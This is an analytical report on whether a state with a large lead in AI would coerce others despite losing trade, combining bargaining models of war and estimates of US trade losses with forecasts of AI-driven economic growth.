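# Would the gains from exploiting a lead in AI outweigh the trade a state would lose?

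## What does the claim say, and how is trade supposed to restrain a strong state?

Commercial peace is the idea that trade makes coercion and war between states less likely. A state that threatens or attacks its trading partners risks losing what it buys from and sells to them, which gives it a reason to hold back. But a state far ahead of all others in artificial intelligence (AI) might gain so much by using its lead against them that the lost trade would no longer affect its choice, even while it still depended on foreign suppliers. Patell and Guest (2026) come close to this claim in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they warn that sums which look very large today might look trivial once AI has greatly enlarged the economy.

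The United States is the obvious candidate for such a lead, and it imports things it cannot easily replace. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from a Washington think tank, puts China's share of the world's gallium supply at 98 percent and of rare-earth processing at 90 percent. The United States also relies on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan for advanced chips.

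Suppose American AI systems have moved far beyond anyone else's. Washington demands that China accept limits on its armed forces, and threatens to disable Chinese computer networks if it refuses. China can respond by stopping its exports of gallium and rare earths. That threat is credible because China imposed export controls on critical minerals during a recent trade dispute, though it later walked them back. American officials would have to weigh the concession against a shortage of materials that American factories need. If trade restrains strong states, the prospect of a shortage should often deter them. According to the claim, officials with a large enough AI lead would go ahead even though they expected the shortage.

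### Two accounts of commercial peace

The older account rests on opportunity cost, meaning that a state that fights a trading partner gives up the gains from trading with it. Montesquieu and Kant both connected commerce with peace. Norman Angell, a British journalist, gave the argument its best-known popular form in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contract, so a conqueror who tries to seize it mostly destroys it. In 1980 the economist Solomon Polachek derived the link between trade and peace from a microeconomic model. *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* (Polachek and Xiang, 2008) argues that nations tend to stop trading with those they fight and that both sides lose by it, so the more two nations trade, the more reason each has to avoid hostility.

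Most of the statistical evidence links trade to less conflict. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that states which trade more with each other have fewer militarised disputes. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) surveys the field and reports that, among states that share a border, Oneal and Russett's results give trade a larger effect than democracy, growth or alliances. Katherine Barbieri, using a different measure of dependence, found that trade increases conflict, though later studies disputed her result.

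James Morrow pointed out that firms trade less where they expect conflict, so some of the correlation between trade and peace may come from fear of war suppressing trade. He also doubted that the deterrent effect could be large, because whatever discourages one side from aggression emboldens the other. None of this evidence includes a state with the kind of advantage described in the claim. It supports the view that trade has some influence in ordinary disputes, but leaves open how much it would have if a state stood to gain far more.

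Morrow and, separately, Gartzke and colleagues proposed a rival account, in which trade keeps the peace by letting states signal their resolve. States often fight because neither side can tell how much the other is willing to endure, and both have reasons to bluff. A state that breaks off valuable trade takes a loss that a bluffer would avoid, so its opponent learns something about its resolve without a fight.

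The two accounts disagree about a simple bargaining example. States A and B contest $100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost A $20. It would cost B between nothing and $40, and only B knows how much. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. If A and B also have trade worth $10 to each of them, war would end that trade. Gartzke and colleagues reasoned that A, knowing that B has $10 more to lose, would ask for $10 more. By this reasoning, B would be as willing to fight as before, so opportunity costs would change the terms of the bargain without making war less likely.

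Polachek and Xiang reply that this is a mathematical mistake, because A has $10 to lose as well and so has its own reason not to push B to the brink. On their calculation A does best to offer $40 whether or not the two states trade. Without trade, B rejects $40 if its costs of fighting are below $10, which happens one time in four. With trade, the offer is worth $50 to B, as much as B could expect from a fight that cost it nothing, so B always accepts. When the costs of fighting lie between 0 and 1, the general result is that trade lowers the probability of war from

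(1 − c₁)/2 to (1 − c₁ − b₁ − b₂)/2,

where c₁ is A's cost of fighting and b₁ and b₂ are the gains from trade to A and B. (The probability is zero when the second expression falls below zero.)

This seems a good defence of the opportunity-cost argument, but it also implies that trade can make coercion easier for a state with an AI lead, even while preventing war. The partner's gains from trade lower the probability of war exactly as much as the leader's own gains do, but they do so by making the partner accept worse terms. In the same model, trade changes A's offer by (b₁ − b₂)/2, so if A has little to lose from a break and its partner has much to lose, A offers less than it would have without trade.

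Both accounts also require the leader to lose something it values when trade breaks off. If the lost trade became trivial to the leader, its own gains from trade would barely count in the opportunity-cost calculation. Giving up that trade would also signal little about its resolve. Polachek and Xiang similarly argue that the signalling model relies on potential trade losses after all.

### Why a promise might not help

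A state that leads in AI could promise to keep trading and to leave its partners alone, but it may later have the power and the motive to break that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there should always be some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. One side's expectation of profit is therefore not enough to explain a war; one must also explain why the two sides missed the bargain. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which the bargain exists but at least one side would have an incentive to renege on it, and no authority above states can enforce it.

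Fearon's main example is a rising power. State A will be much stronger next year than it is now, and everyone knows it. Once stronger, A will demand the most that B would concede rather than fight. B can foresee this, and even if A gives B everything in dispute this year, that may not make up for all the later years of accepting A's terms. If it doesn't, B does better to attack before A grows stronger, even though neither side has misjudged the other. In Fearon's account, B doesn't need to expect a future invasion to attack, because its motive is fear of the peace it would have to accept.

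Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the size and speed of the shift in power are what matter. Let Δ be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and let d be the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If both states care about the future nearly as much as about the present, the declining state prefers to fight now whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Lost trade adds to what war destroys, so it raises that threshold. If lost trade brought the destruction up to three tenths, the shift would have to exceed about 43 points.

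An AI lead could cause the kind of large, rapid shift that Powell describes. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state approaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before the state reaches it. Trade should help, because a leader that would suffer from a break in trade has a reason to keep its word. If the claim is right, that reason weakens just when the leader's partners most need to rely on it.

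### An AI lead is less than world domination

Discussions of such a leader often turn to the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). A post by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a similar definition, but add that the state must be able to sustain its position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, partly because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept.

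An AI lead is an advantage over other states in the capability and use of advanced AI. It comes in degrees and is weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz rightly points out that a state can be much more powerful than an opponent and still be unable to subdue it, and gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could presumably take the gallium. The claim is harder to assess, and more interesting, for a leading state that lacks such an advantage and still has to buy what it needs.

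Such a leader can exploit its lead in two ways. *Coercion* means obtaining concessions by threatening or inflicting harm, such as denying another state access to AI. *Defection* means breaking an agreement or an established restraint once doing so benefits the leader, for instance by abandoning a treaty that limits military uses of AI. A *rupture* is a large and sudden loss of trade between the leader and some or all of its partners. Coercion does not always lead to a rupture, because the supplier may give in and keep shipping, as B always does in the second version of the $100 example. A rupture can also come first, if frightened partners cut the leader off before it has threatened anybody.

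### The comparison as an inequality

All of this fits into one line. The leader exploits its lead when

**p·G > (1 − p)·H + T + R.**

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. G is the marginal gain from exploitation, meaning what the leader would get beyond what it would have had by continuing to trade in peace. G therefore excludes much of the wealth that AI might bring, because the leader would get it anyway. H is the harm the leader suffers if the attempt fails, such as retaliation after a botched first strike. T is the expected trade loss, which is the consumption the leader would lose in a rupture multiplied by the chance that a rupture happens. R covers all other losses from trying, whether or not the attempt succeeds, including lasting distrust and the flight of foreign capital. Gartzke and colleagues think foreign capital reacts more sharply to political violence than trade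 does. G, H, T and R have to be in the same unit, such as a share of the leader's total consumption over a fixed period.

T is an expected loss, so heavy dependence on a supplier does not necessarily make it large. A leader that imports nearly all its gallium from one supplier can still estimate T as close to zero if it is confident that the supplier will back down. It may be wrong, and Fearon's work is largely about why states make such mistakes.

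To see when trade matters, take T out of the inequality and see whether the decision changes. Write N for what remains of the expected gain after every cost except trade:

N = p·G − (1 − p)·H − R.

Trade changes the leader's decision only when N is greater than zero and no greater than T. If N is zero or less, the leader would hold back even if it had no trade to lose. If N is greater than T, it goes ahead and accepts the loss. The invented figures below are percentages of the leader's consumption, with p fixed at 0.6 and T at 3.

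| Situation | G | H | R | N | Without trade at risk | With trade at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | Exploits | Holds back |
| Enormous prize | 50 | 2 | 1 | 28.2 | Exploits | Exploits |
| Failure would be disastrous | 5 | 20 | 1 | −6 | Holds back | Holds back |
| Other costs are high | 5 | 2 | 10 | −7.8 | Holds back | Holds back |
| Enormous prize, enormous danger | 50 | 70 | 1 | 1 | Exploits | Holds back |

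The claim, as usually stated, describes the second row. The third and fourth rows also fit its wording, because the lost trade doesn't affect the choice there either, but in those rows the leader keeps the peace. Showing that trade has become irrelevant therefore doesn't show that the leader will exploit its lead. The last row shows why the size of the gain alone is not enough to predict the choice, because an ordinary trade loss can still change the decision when a huge gain and a huge danger nearly cancel out.

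The inequality treats the state as a single decision-maker, but leaders may enjoy the gains from a confrontation while their citizens suffer the harm. Fearon leaves that possibility out of his own theory, though he thinks it very important in practice. The inequality also covers only the state's decision to try to exploit its lead. Whether the attempt leads to a concession, a rupture or a war depends on the other side as well.

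### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Nobody in this literature seems to assert the claim outright as a prediction about trade. In a February 2026 paper, Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so, and so make a preventive attack less likely. One obstacle, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise has to stay believable after the balance of power has changed. They observe that if AI brings massive growth, amounts of money that are very large today "might seem trivial by tomorrow's standards", so an incentive that would bind the United States now might not bind it then.

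This is a difficulty for anyone designing a reassurance, but it is conditional. Patell and Guest do not forecast growth on this scale, or that the United States would exploit its position if such growth occurred. They also think restraint is easier to demonstrate when adversaries are unsure of both American capabilities and intentions, as they realistically would be.

Their formal model contains a condition closely related to the inequality. An aggressive state with a decisive strategic advantage refrains from using it only if it would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from domination. Success is certain in this case, so p is 1, H drops out, and T and R alone must match all of G.

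Patell and Guest's remark about growth applies to fixed sums, such as a $100 billion deposit that the United States might place with a third party as a guarantee of good behaviour. Such a deposit would matter less as the American economy grew. They note that the deposit could instead rise with the economy, or consist of something that AI cannot make more abundant. Lost imports might also matter less as the economy grows, or they might grow along with the economy that uses them.

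## How much would the leader lose if trade broke down?

Most estimates of the loss for the United States lie between about 1 and 8 percent of a year's consumption. They vary largely because economists differ on how hard it would be to replace foreign goods and how much time to allow for doing so. Some much higher figures also include the damage that a war would do even to a country with no trade.

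This report converts these percentages into dollars using a US GDP of $33 trillion a year. GDP was $30.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Later growth rates, up to the 6.2 percent in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), bring it to about $33 trillion. The trade models discussed here treat consumption as everything a country's income buys, so GDP is roughly the right base.

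### Losing all trade

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many different trade models agree on what a country would lose by giving up trade altogether. As a share of real consumption, the loss is

1 − λ^(1/ε).

Here λ is the domestic share, the fraction of the country's spending that goes to its own products. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how strongly trade falls when trade costs rise. If ε is 5, a 1 percent rise in the cost of importing lowers imports by about 5 percent relative to purchases of domestic goods. When ε is low, buyers keep paying for the foreign product because they can't easily do without it.

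Let p be the price of domestic goods and P the price index for everything the country buys, including imports. Access to imports brings P below p. In these models the domestic share λ equals (P/p)^ε, so P/p equals λ^(1/ε). Without imports the country would pay p for everything, so its income would buy only λ^(1/ε) times as much as before.

With λ at 0.91 and ε at 5, the United States would lose about 1.9 percent of its consumption, or $620 billion a year. Americans spend nine cents of every dollar on foreign goods, but they would lose much less than that because they could spend the money on domestic substitutes and lose only the difference in value. The loss would be larger if the substitutes were worse, reaching 4.6 percent if ε were 2 and 9 percent if it were 1.

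Smaller economies usually have more to lose. OECD data for 2018, reported in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025), show that Canada and Mexico together spent 81 percent of their money on their own products, while China spent nearly 95 percent on its own. If ε is 5, these shares imply a loss of 4.1 percent for Canada and Mexico and 1.1 percent for China. By this measure, China would lose less from complete isolation than the United States would.

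*The US Gains From Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) treats imports as purchases of the services of foreign workers and capital, and measures the gains from trade by what Americans would pay to keep access to those services. The estimates it reviews range from 2 to 8 percent of GDP, or roughly $0.7 to $2.6 trillion a year. The range is wide partly because nobody has observed American demand at prices high enough to stop imports completely. Economists have to extrapolate from much smaller price changes, and the last shipments of an essential good may be worth far more to the buyer than the first ones it gives up.

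### Why hard-to-replace inputs raise the figure

A single elasticity for the whole economy can hide the goods whose loss would do the most damage. Suppose 99 percent of a country's spending goes to ordinary goods, with a domestic share of 0.92 and an elasticity of 5. The other 1 percent goes to special materials, with a domestic share of 0.1 and an elasticity of 1. Applying one formula to the whole economy, with an elasticity of 5, gives a loss of 1.8 percent. Treating the two groups separately, and holding their shares of spending fixed, gives 3.9 percent. More than half of that loss comes from the materials.

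The example still understates the problem, because it treats the materials as something people consume directly. Factories use gallium to make components that go into other products, so a shortage raises the cost of domestic goods as well as imported ones. Mayer and colleagues calculate that these links between industries account for between a third and 80 percent of large economies' exposure to higher trade costs. In 2020 the links made the American economy more than three times as sensitive to changes in Chinese productivity as it would have been if Americans had bought only finished goods from China.

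The loss also depends on whether industries can replace one kind of input with another. A carmaker that runs out of chips can't compensate by using more steel. Mayer and colleagues allow for this by setting low elasticities of substitution between different types of goods, and a very low one between a firm's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital.

All these estimates assume that the economy has had time to adjust. New mines and factories take years to build, so the loss could be much larger soon after a rupture than once they are running. But the formula also assumes that a country loses all its trade, and a rupture with one rival would leave most American trade in place. About 1.7 percent of American spending went to Chinese products in 2018.

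### What a war with China would cost

Trade might break down during a war, which would do damage of its own. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Mayer and colleagues separate that damage from the cost of lost trade for a war between the United States and China. They combine a model of bargaining between the two governments with a model of world trade.

When a dispute begins, each government privately learns how its gains and losses from war differ from the economic costs that both can calculate. Each then announces a total cost of war. If the two announcements add up to more than zero, peace holds, and the government that announced the higher cost makes a concession worth half the difference. Otherwise they fight. Announcing a lower cost wins better terms, so a government that would lose heavily has a reason to understate its losses. If both understate their costs, they can end up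 in a war that truthful announcements would have prevented. Real governments don't negotiate this way, but Mayer and colleagues show that no other procedure would give two governments a better result on average, as long as each remained free to walk away.

The key quantity is the opportunity cost of war, the difference between a country's real consumption in peace and in war from all causes, including lost trade. Write O₁ and O₂ for the two countries' costs. The probability of a peaceful settlement is

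((O₁ + O₂)/η)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where η measures how much private information the governments have. The concession that country 1 can expect to make is

(O₁ − O₂)/2.

The sum of the two costs therefore determines the risk of war, and the difference between them determines which state makes concessions to keep the peace. Trade affects both outcomes only by changing O₁ and O₂. It has the same two effects in Polachek and Xiang's model.

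In an extension of their model, Mayer and colleagues let the countries fight over something valuable, with the better-armed country more likely to win. The better-armed country then receives a larger concession in peacetime, but the probability of peace doesn't change, because whatever one country expects to win, the other expects to lose. If an AI lead worked purely as military strength that both sides could observe, the leader would get better terms without making war more likely. But the rival may not know how strong the leader is when the technology is new.

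To estimate O₁ and O₂, Mayer and colleagues fit the trade model to data for 1995 to 2020, then use it to simulate a conventional war, leaving out deaths. They lower productivity until output in both countries falls by 13 percent, a figure from research on large interstate wars over about 150 years. They also raise the cost of trade by about 59 percent between the two countries and by 2.6 percent between either of them and the rest of the world.

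The estimates of lost trade come from *Collateral Damage* (Glick and Taylor, 2010), which studied how wars disrupt trade, using data that include both world wars. It compared actual trade with the amount predicted from the size of countries' economies and the distance between them. According to Mayer and colleagues, trade between warring countries fell by 85 percent, and their trade with neutral countries fell by 12 percent. The 12 percent drop matters for the United States because the country buys about four times as much from the rest of the world as from China.

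On this calibration, the cost of a war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 percent of real consumption. Mayer and colleagues attribute only about 1.3 percentage points to lost trade, and most of the remainder to the assumed fall in productivity. In today's economy the whole loss would be about $4.4 trillion a year and the trade part about $0.4 trillion. (They measure the loss in logarithms, and 14.4 on that scale corresponds to a fall of 13.4 percent.)

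Even so, 1.3 points is more than the simple formula gives. If American purchases from China fell by 85 percent and those from everyone else by 12 percent, the formula with ε at 5 would give a loss of just under half a percent. Most of the difference probably comes from the links between industries and the difficulty of replacing one type of input with another.

Only the 1.3 points count towards T, the expected trade loss. The rest is a cost of fighting, which the United States would bear even if it had never traded with China. Another 1.3 points is unlikely to deter a government willing to risk losing 13, unless its decision was already close. Trade would matter more if the leader coerced a supplier without going to war, because lost trade could then be its main economic cost.

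The figures separate trade losses from other damage only roughly. Countries in past wars also lost trade, so the 13 percent fall in output probably includes some of the effects of that loss, and trade may account for more than 1.3 points. But 13 percent could be too high for a country fighting far from its own territory. With either correction, the trade loss would still not look large compared with the total.

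### Trading less with a rival

Trade with China also affects what the United States can get in negotiations. In Mayer and colleagues' model, China had more to lose from a war in the mid-1990s, so it made concessions worth about 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace. That would be about $66 billion a year today. These concessions shrank as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, and they had effectively disappeared by 2015.

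One response is to decouple, or deliberately reduce trade with the rival. Mayer and colleagues find that this may reduce the concessions the United States has to make, because it would have less to lose from a war. But it also raises the risk of war, because both sides have less reason to avoid one. In their simulation for 2018, a tariff increase that raises the cost of importing Chinese goods by 25 percent cuts Chinese exports to the United States by about two-thirds and lowers the probability of a peaceful settlement by about three percentage points. The concessions hardly change, because China would also have less to lose from a war once it had lost American customers.

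A small fall in the two countries' combined cost of war has a surprisingly large effect on the risk of war, because the formula squares that cost. When peace is nearly certain, a 1 percent fall in the cost lowers the probability of peace by about two percentage points. A fall of only about 1.5 percent, or 0.4 percentage points of consumption across the two countries, is enough to explain the result.

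Mayer and colleagues conclude that the best increase in trade costs for the United States is 8 percent. If it ignored the risk of war, it would choose 13 percent, because a large buyer can use tariffs to push down the prices it pays. These results assume that a dispute in 2018 would certainly have ended peacefully, which nobody can check. Mayer and colleagues set the parameter η to make this true in their model. When they assume instead that peace had a 70 percent chance or less, there is also a security reason for modest decoupling, because reducing the losses from a war is worth more when war is more likely.

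The paradox is relevant to a leader that stops caring about lost trade. Such a leader would have less to lose from a war, much as it would under decoupling, so peace would be less likely. But at the calibrated values, trade accounts for only about a tenth of the leader's loss from war, so the damage to productivity would still deter both sides.

### A world split into blocs

Other countries might have to choose a side. The International Monetary Fund staff paper *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023) reports estimates that the long-run cost of broken trade links would be 0.2 to 7 percent of world GDP. The low figure is for limited restrictions and easy adjustment, and the high figure is for a severe split with costly adjustment. Adding barriers to the spread of technology raised the estimated loss to between 8 and 12 percent of GDP in some countries. World GDP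 is about $110 trillion, so a 7 percent loss would be about $7.7 trillion a year.

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022), by economists at the World Trade Organization, also models a split between a Western and an Eastern bloc. It finds losses as large as 12 percent in some regions. Poorer regions lose the most because they would learn less from richer ones through trade. Losses would therefore be more uneven than the domestic shares suggest, since China's low dependence on imports would not protect it from losing access to foreign technology. World averages are also a poor guide to T, because they include large losses that would fall on the leader's partners and rivals.

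### The first year of a war over Taiwan

The most detailed recent estimate of a sudden rupture concerns Taiwan, which makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which run phones and AI systems. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war in which China invades the island and the United States intervenes. It estimated that world GDP would be 9.6 percent lower after the first year, a loss of about $10.6 trillion. Its estimate two years earlier was similar, at about $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*.

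The United States would lose 6.6 percent of GDP, or about $2.2 trillion. China would lose 11 percent, the European Union 10.9 percent, Japan 14.7 percent and South Korea 23 percent. Britain would lose 6.1 percent, slightly less than the United States. Bloomberg Economics assumed a 40 percent fall for Taiwan, based on the effects of other modern wars.

Three kinds of disruption produce these figures. First, trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods, and fighting closes ports and shipping routes. Second, industries that use chips cut production in line with the supply of chips. Outside China, output falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and by 65 percent in other chip-using industries, such as cars. Third, a shock hits financial markets, about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

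Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the American loss is about five times the 1.3 points that Mayer and colleagues attribute to trade. It includes the loss of Taiwanese chips and a financial shock, and it gives firms almost no chance to find substitutes. Mayer and colleagues consider only disrupted trade, and their elasticities allow buyers to turn to other suppliers. The short time to adjust may also explain why China loses more than the United States in Bloomberg's estimate but less under the simple formula. A country that makes nearly everything it consumes can still suffer badly in the year it loses its foreign customers and suppliers.

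Bloomberg Economics leaves out some things that could make the American loss larger. It doesn't count shortages of critical minerals or magnets, although it expects China to ban their export immediately. Its scenario also excludes the worst costs of such a war, which would come from attacks on the American or Chinese mainland or any use of nuclear weapons. American markets depend heavily on optimism about AI, so the financial shock could be worse than the model estimates. Losing chips would also slow AI development, which first-year GDP would not fully show. Stockpiles of chips, however, would reduce the damage.

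### From a first-year loss to T

The table shows the main estimates for the United States, converted at a GDP of $33 trillion.

| Estimate | What happens | Period | US loss | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, ε = 5 | All trade ends | After adjustment | 1.9% | $0.6 trillion |
| Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare | All trade ends | After adjustment | 2–8% | $0.7–2.6 trillion |
| Mayer and colleagues, trade only | Most trade with China and some with others ends | During a war | 1.3 points | $0.4 trillion |
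| Mayer and colleagues, total | The same, plus war damage | During a war | 14.4% (in logarithms) | $4.4 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | Trade with China ends, chip supplies collapse and markets fall | First year | 6.6% | $2.2 trillion |

Any gain from exploiting an AI lead could last for many years, so comparing it with only the first year's loss would be misleading. As a rough illustration, suppose that the United States loses 6.6 percent of its consumption in the first year and that the loss gradually falls to a permanent 1.9 percent, with half of the remaining gap closing each year. The 1.9 percent figure is cautious because it is the formula's result for a permanent loss of all trade. Over ten years the losses would add up to about 28 percent of one year's consumption, an average of 2.8 percent a year, or $9.4 trillion in total if the economy stayed the same size. About two-thirds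 of the total comes from the permanent loss.

If the leader thought there was a 50 percent chance that trade would break down, T would be 1.4 percent of consumption a year over the decade, or about $470 billion a year. The potential loss of trade would then deter the leader from exploiting its lead only if its expected gain from doing so, after all other costs, was no more than T.

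## How much could an AI lead be worth?

An expected trade loss of about $470 billion a year is small compared with many forecasts of what AI could add to the American economy. But having advanced AI, having it before other countries, and using it against them bring separate benefits. Most of the growth would come from simply having AI, so it is not part of G, the marginal gain from exploitation, though it may change how much a trade loss matters. The size and duration of the lead limit what the leader can exploit.

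### Growth from AI that assists people

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he expected the true figure to be below 0.53 percent because many tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, which gives AI little to learn from. A gain of 0.66 percent would be worth about $220 billion a year in today's economy, less than half the expected trade loss.

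Other economists disputed some of the evidence behind his estimate. Aghion and Bunel put the gain at about 0.7 percentage points a year, or 7 percent over a decade, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners*. It extrapolated that figure from its research on how people use Claude. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and firms would have to train staff and reorganise their work before seeing such gains.

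National statistics show little sign of these gains so far. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the United States had not really started to see the effects of generative AI. American productivity had begun to rise faster four or five years earlier, and he thought this might be because firms had tried to economise during the pandemic's labour shortage. But in a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 percent did not use AI at all and only 7 percent used it significantly. The lack of a visible effect is therefore only weak evidence about what AI would do once firms relied on it.

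### Growth from AI that replaces people

Estimates become much larger if AI can do a whole job without human help. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, simulated two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can replace both workers and researchers, and output is

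Y = K^α · [A(L + ωN)]^(1 − α).

K is physical capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α, capital's share of output, is 0.35. Growth in Tool World depends on a slowly growing population and on new ideas, which become harder to find. In Agent World, investment in computers increases the number of agents. The agents also do research that improves technology, and the resulting output pays for more computers.

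Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different parameter values. Agent World grew by 5.8 percent a year on average and Tool World by 2.0 percent, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was only 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth pulled up the average. Those runs raised average GDP even more. By 2045, Agent World's average GDP was 3.7 times as large as that of an economy without AI, but its median growth rate implies a GDP only about 1.7 times as large.

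The table converts these estimates into dollars at today's GDP of $33 trillion, on the assumption that output rises by the same percentage as productivity.

| Estimate | Role of AI | Gain over an economy without it | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Assists with some tasks | At most 0.66% after ten years | $0.2 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel | Assists with some tasks | 7% after ten years | $2.4 trillion |
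| Anthropic | Existing models spread | 20% after ten years | $6.4 trillion |
| Sytsma, median growth | Agents replace people | 72% by 2045 | $24 trillion |
| Sytsma, average GDP | Agents replace people | 268% by 2045 | $88 trillion |

Sytsma describes his results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. He assumes that the agents are safe, that they can replace people in any job and that the economy adopts them without disruption. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. He had no direct evidence for that number and tried values across a thousandfold range.

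### Why a few hard tasks could hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti doubt that output would rise nearly as fast as AI's abilities. In their model, tasks are "weak links", which means that unlimited output of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that production requires 100 equally important tasks, and that output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each. If AI made 50 of the tasks unlimited while workers stayed in their old jobs, output would only double. If it did the same for 99 tasks, output would rise a hundredfold, with most of the gain coming from the last few tasks automated.

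Jones and Tonetti also studied how automation has contributed to past growth. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at those they already performed, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. They warn that the figures in their draft may change.

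The results of their simulations depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in about 2060. The infinite figure is a sign that the model has broken down, but the date is still informative because it puts the explosion more than thirty years away even with very rapid automation, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

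Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links can delay the benefits of AI and make its dangers arrive sooner. Someone could do great harm by using AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system. A state might therefore gain a powerful means of coercion long before AI made it much richer.

Other models produce faster growth, largely by making the remaining tasks easier to automate. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Energy limits and the cost of rapid expansion slow this process. GATE leaves out data shortages, which could make it too optimistic, but it also leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which could make it too pessimistic. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that data and capital can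 produce explosive growth together, though neither can alone. It treats all tasks alike, so no task is unusually hard to automate.

According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a new model by Davidson and colleagues can produce an explosion even with bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. The dispute is therefore mainly about how quickly the hardest tasks would be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that the last of these may be checking AI's work. If people have to verify the results, their time could limit growth even after AI has taken over 99 percent of the execution.

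### Could AI research speed itself up?

AI could improve much faster if it automated its own development. One measure of this possibility is r, the number of times AI research labour would double for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growth in labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and slows if r is below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. Automation had not yet raised research productivity enough to start this process, though newer systems were probably getting close.

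Both conditions may fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, data and computing power that could slow progress. Computing power might be especially hard to replace, because researchers need it both to run experiments and to operate the AI that designs them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that lasting acceleration requires two kinds of improvement. AI must become able to do more research tasks, or human researchers will limit progress. It must also come to need less computing power to run, or a fixed stock of computers will support only a fixed number of automated researchers.

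If AI research accelerated, GDP growth might not accelerate as much, because bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy would still limit the gains from better software. But faster research could still give one country a large technological lead before its measured GDP grew much.

### The benefit of being first

Having AI sooner is valuable even if every other country gets it at the same time. Sytsma estimates that bringing Agent World forward by one year would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, or roughly $20 trillion today, though he stresses the uncertainty. His model contains only one economy, so none of this value comes from being ahead of other countries.

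The most obvious economic benefit of being first is the chance to sell AI to others before they have a good substitute. Countries outside the United States produce about $77 trillion a year, so if AI raised their output by 10 percent, the increase would be $7.7 trillion. If American firms had no serious competitors and kept a fifth of the increase as profit, they would earn about $1.5 trillion a year. If competition cut their share to a twentieth, they would earn about $0.4 trillion. The benefit of being first would then be about $1.2 trillion a year, or 3.5 percent of American GDP.

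These figures are invented, but they show that an economic advantage over other countries can depend on trade with them. The leader would lose those profits if trade with its customers broke down, so they add to T, the expected trade loss, rather than to G. The leader could also gain from losing its monopoly if cheap foreign AI lowered the price of its imports or produced discoveries it could use. Being richer than a rival would help the leader in a contest for power, where it could spend more on weapons, computers and concessions to third countries, but it does not in itself increase the leader's consumption.

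### How a lead could widen by itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early AI lead would grow instead of fading. He calls a lead that widens itself a decisive economic advantage. It does not amount to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

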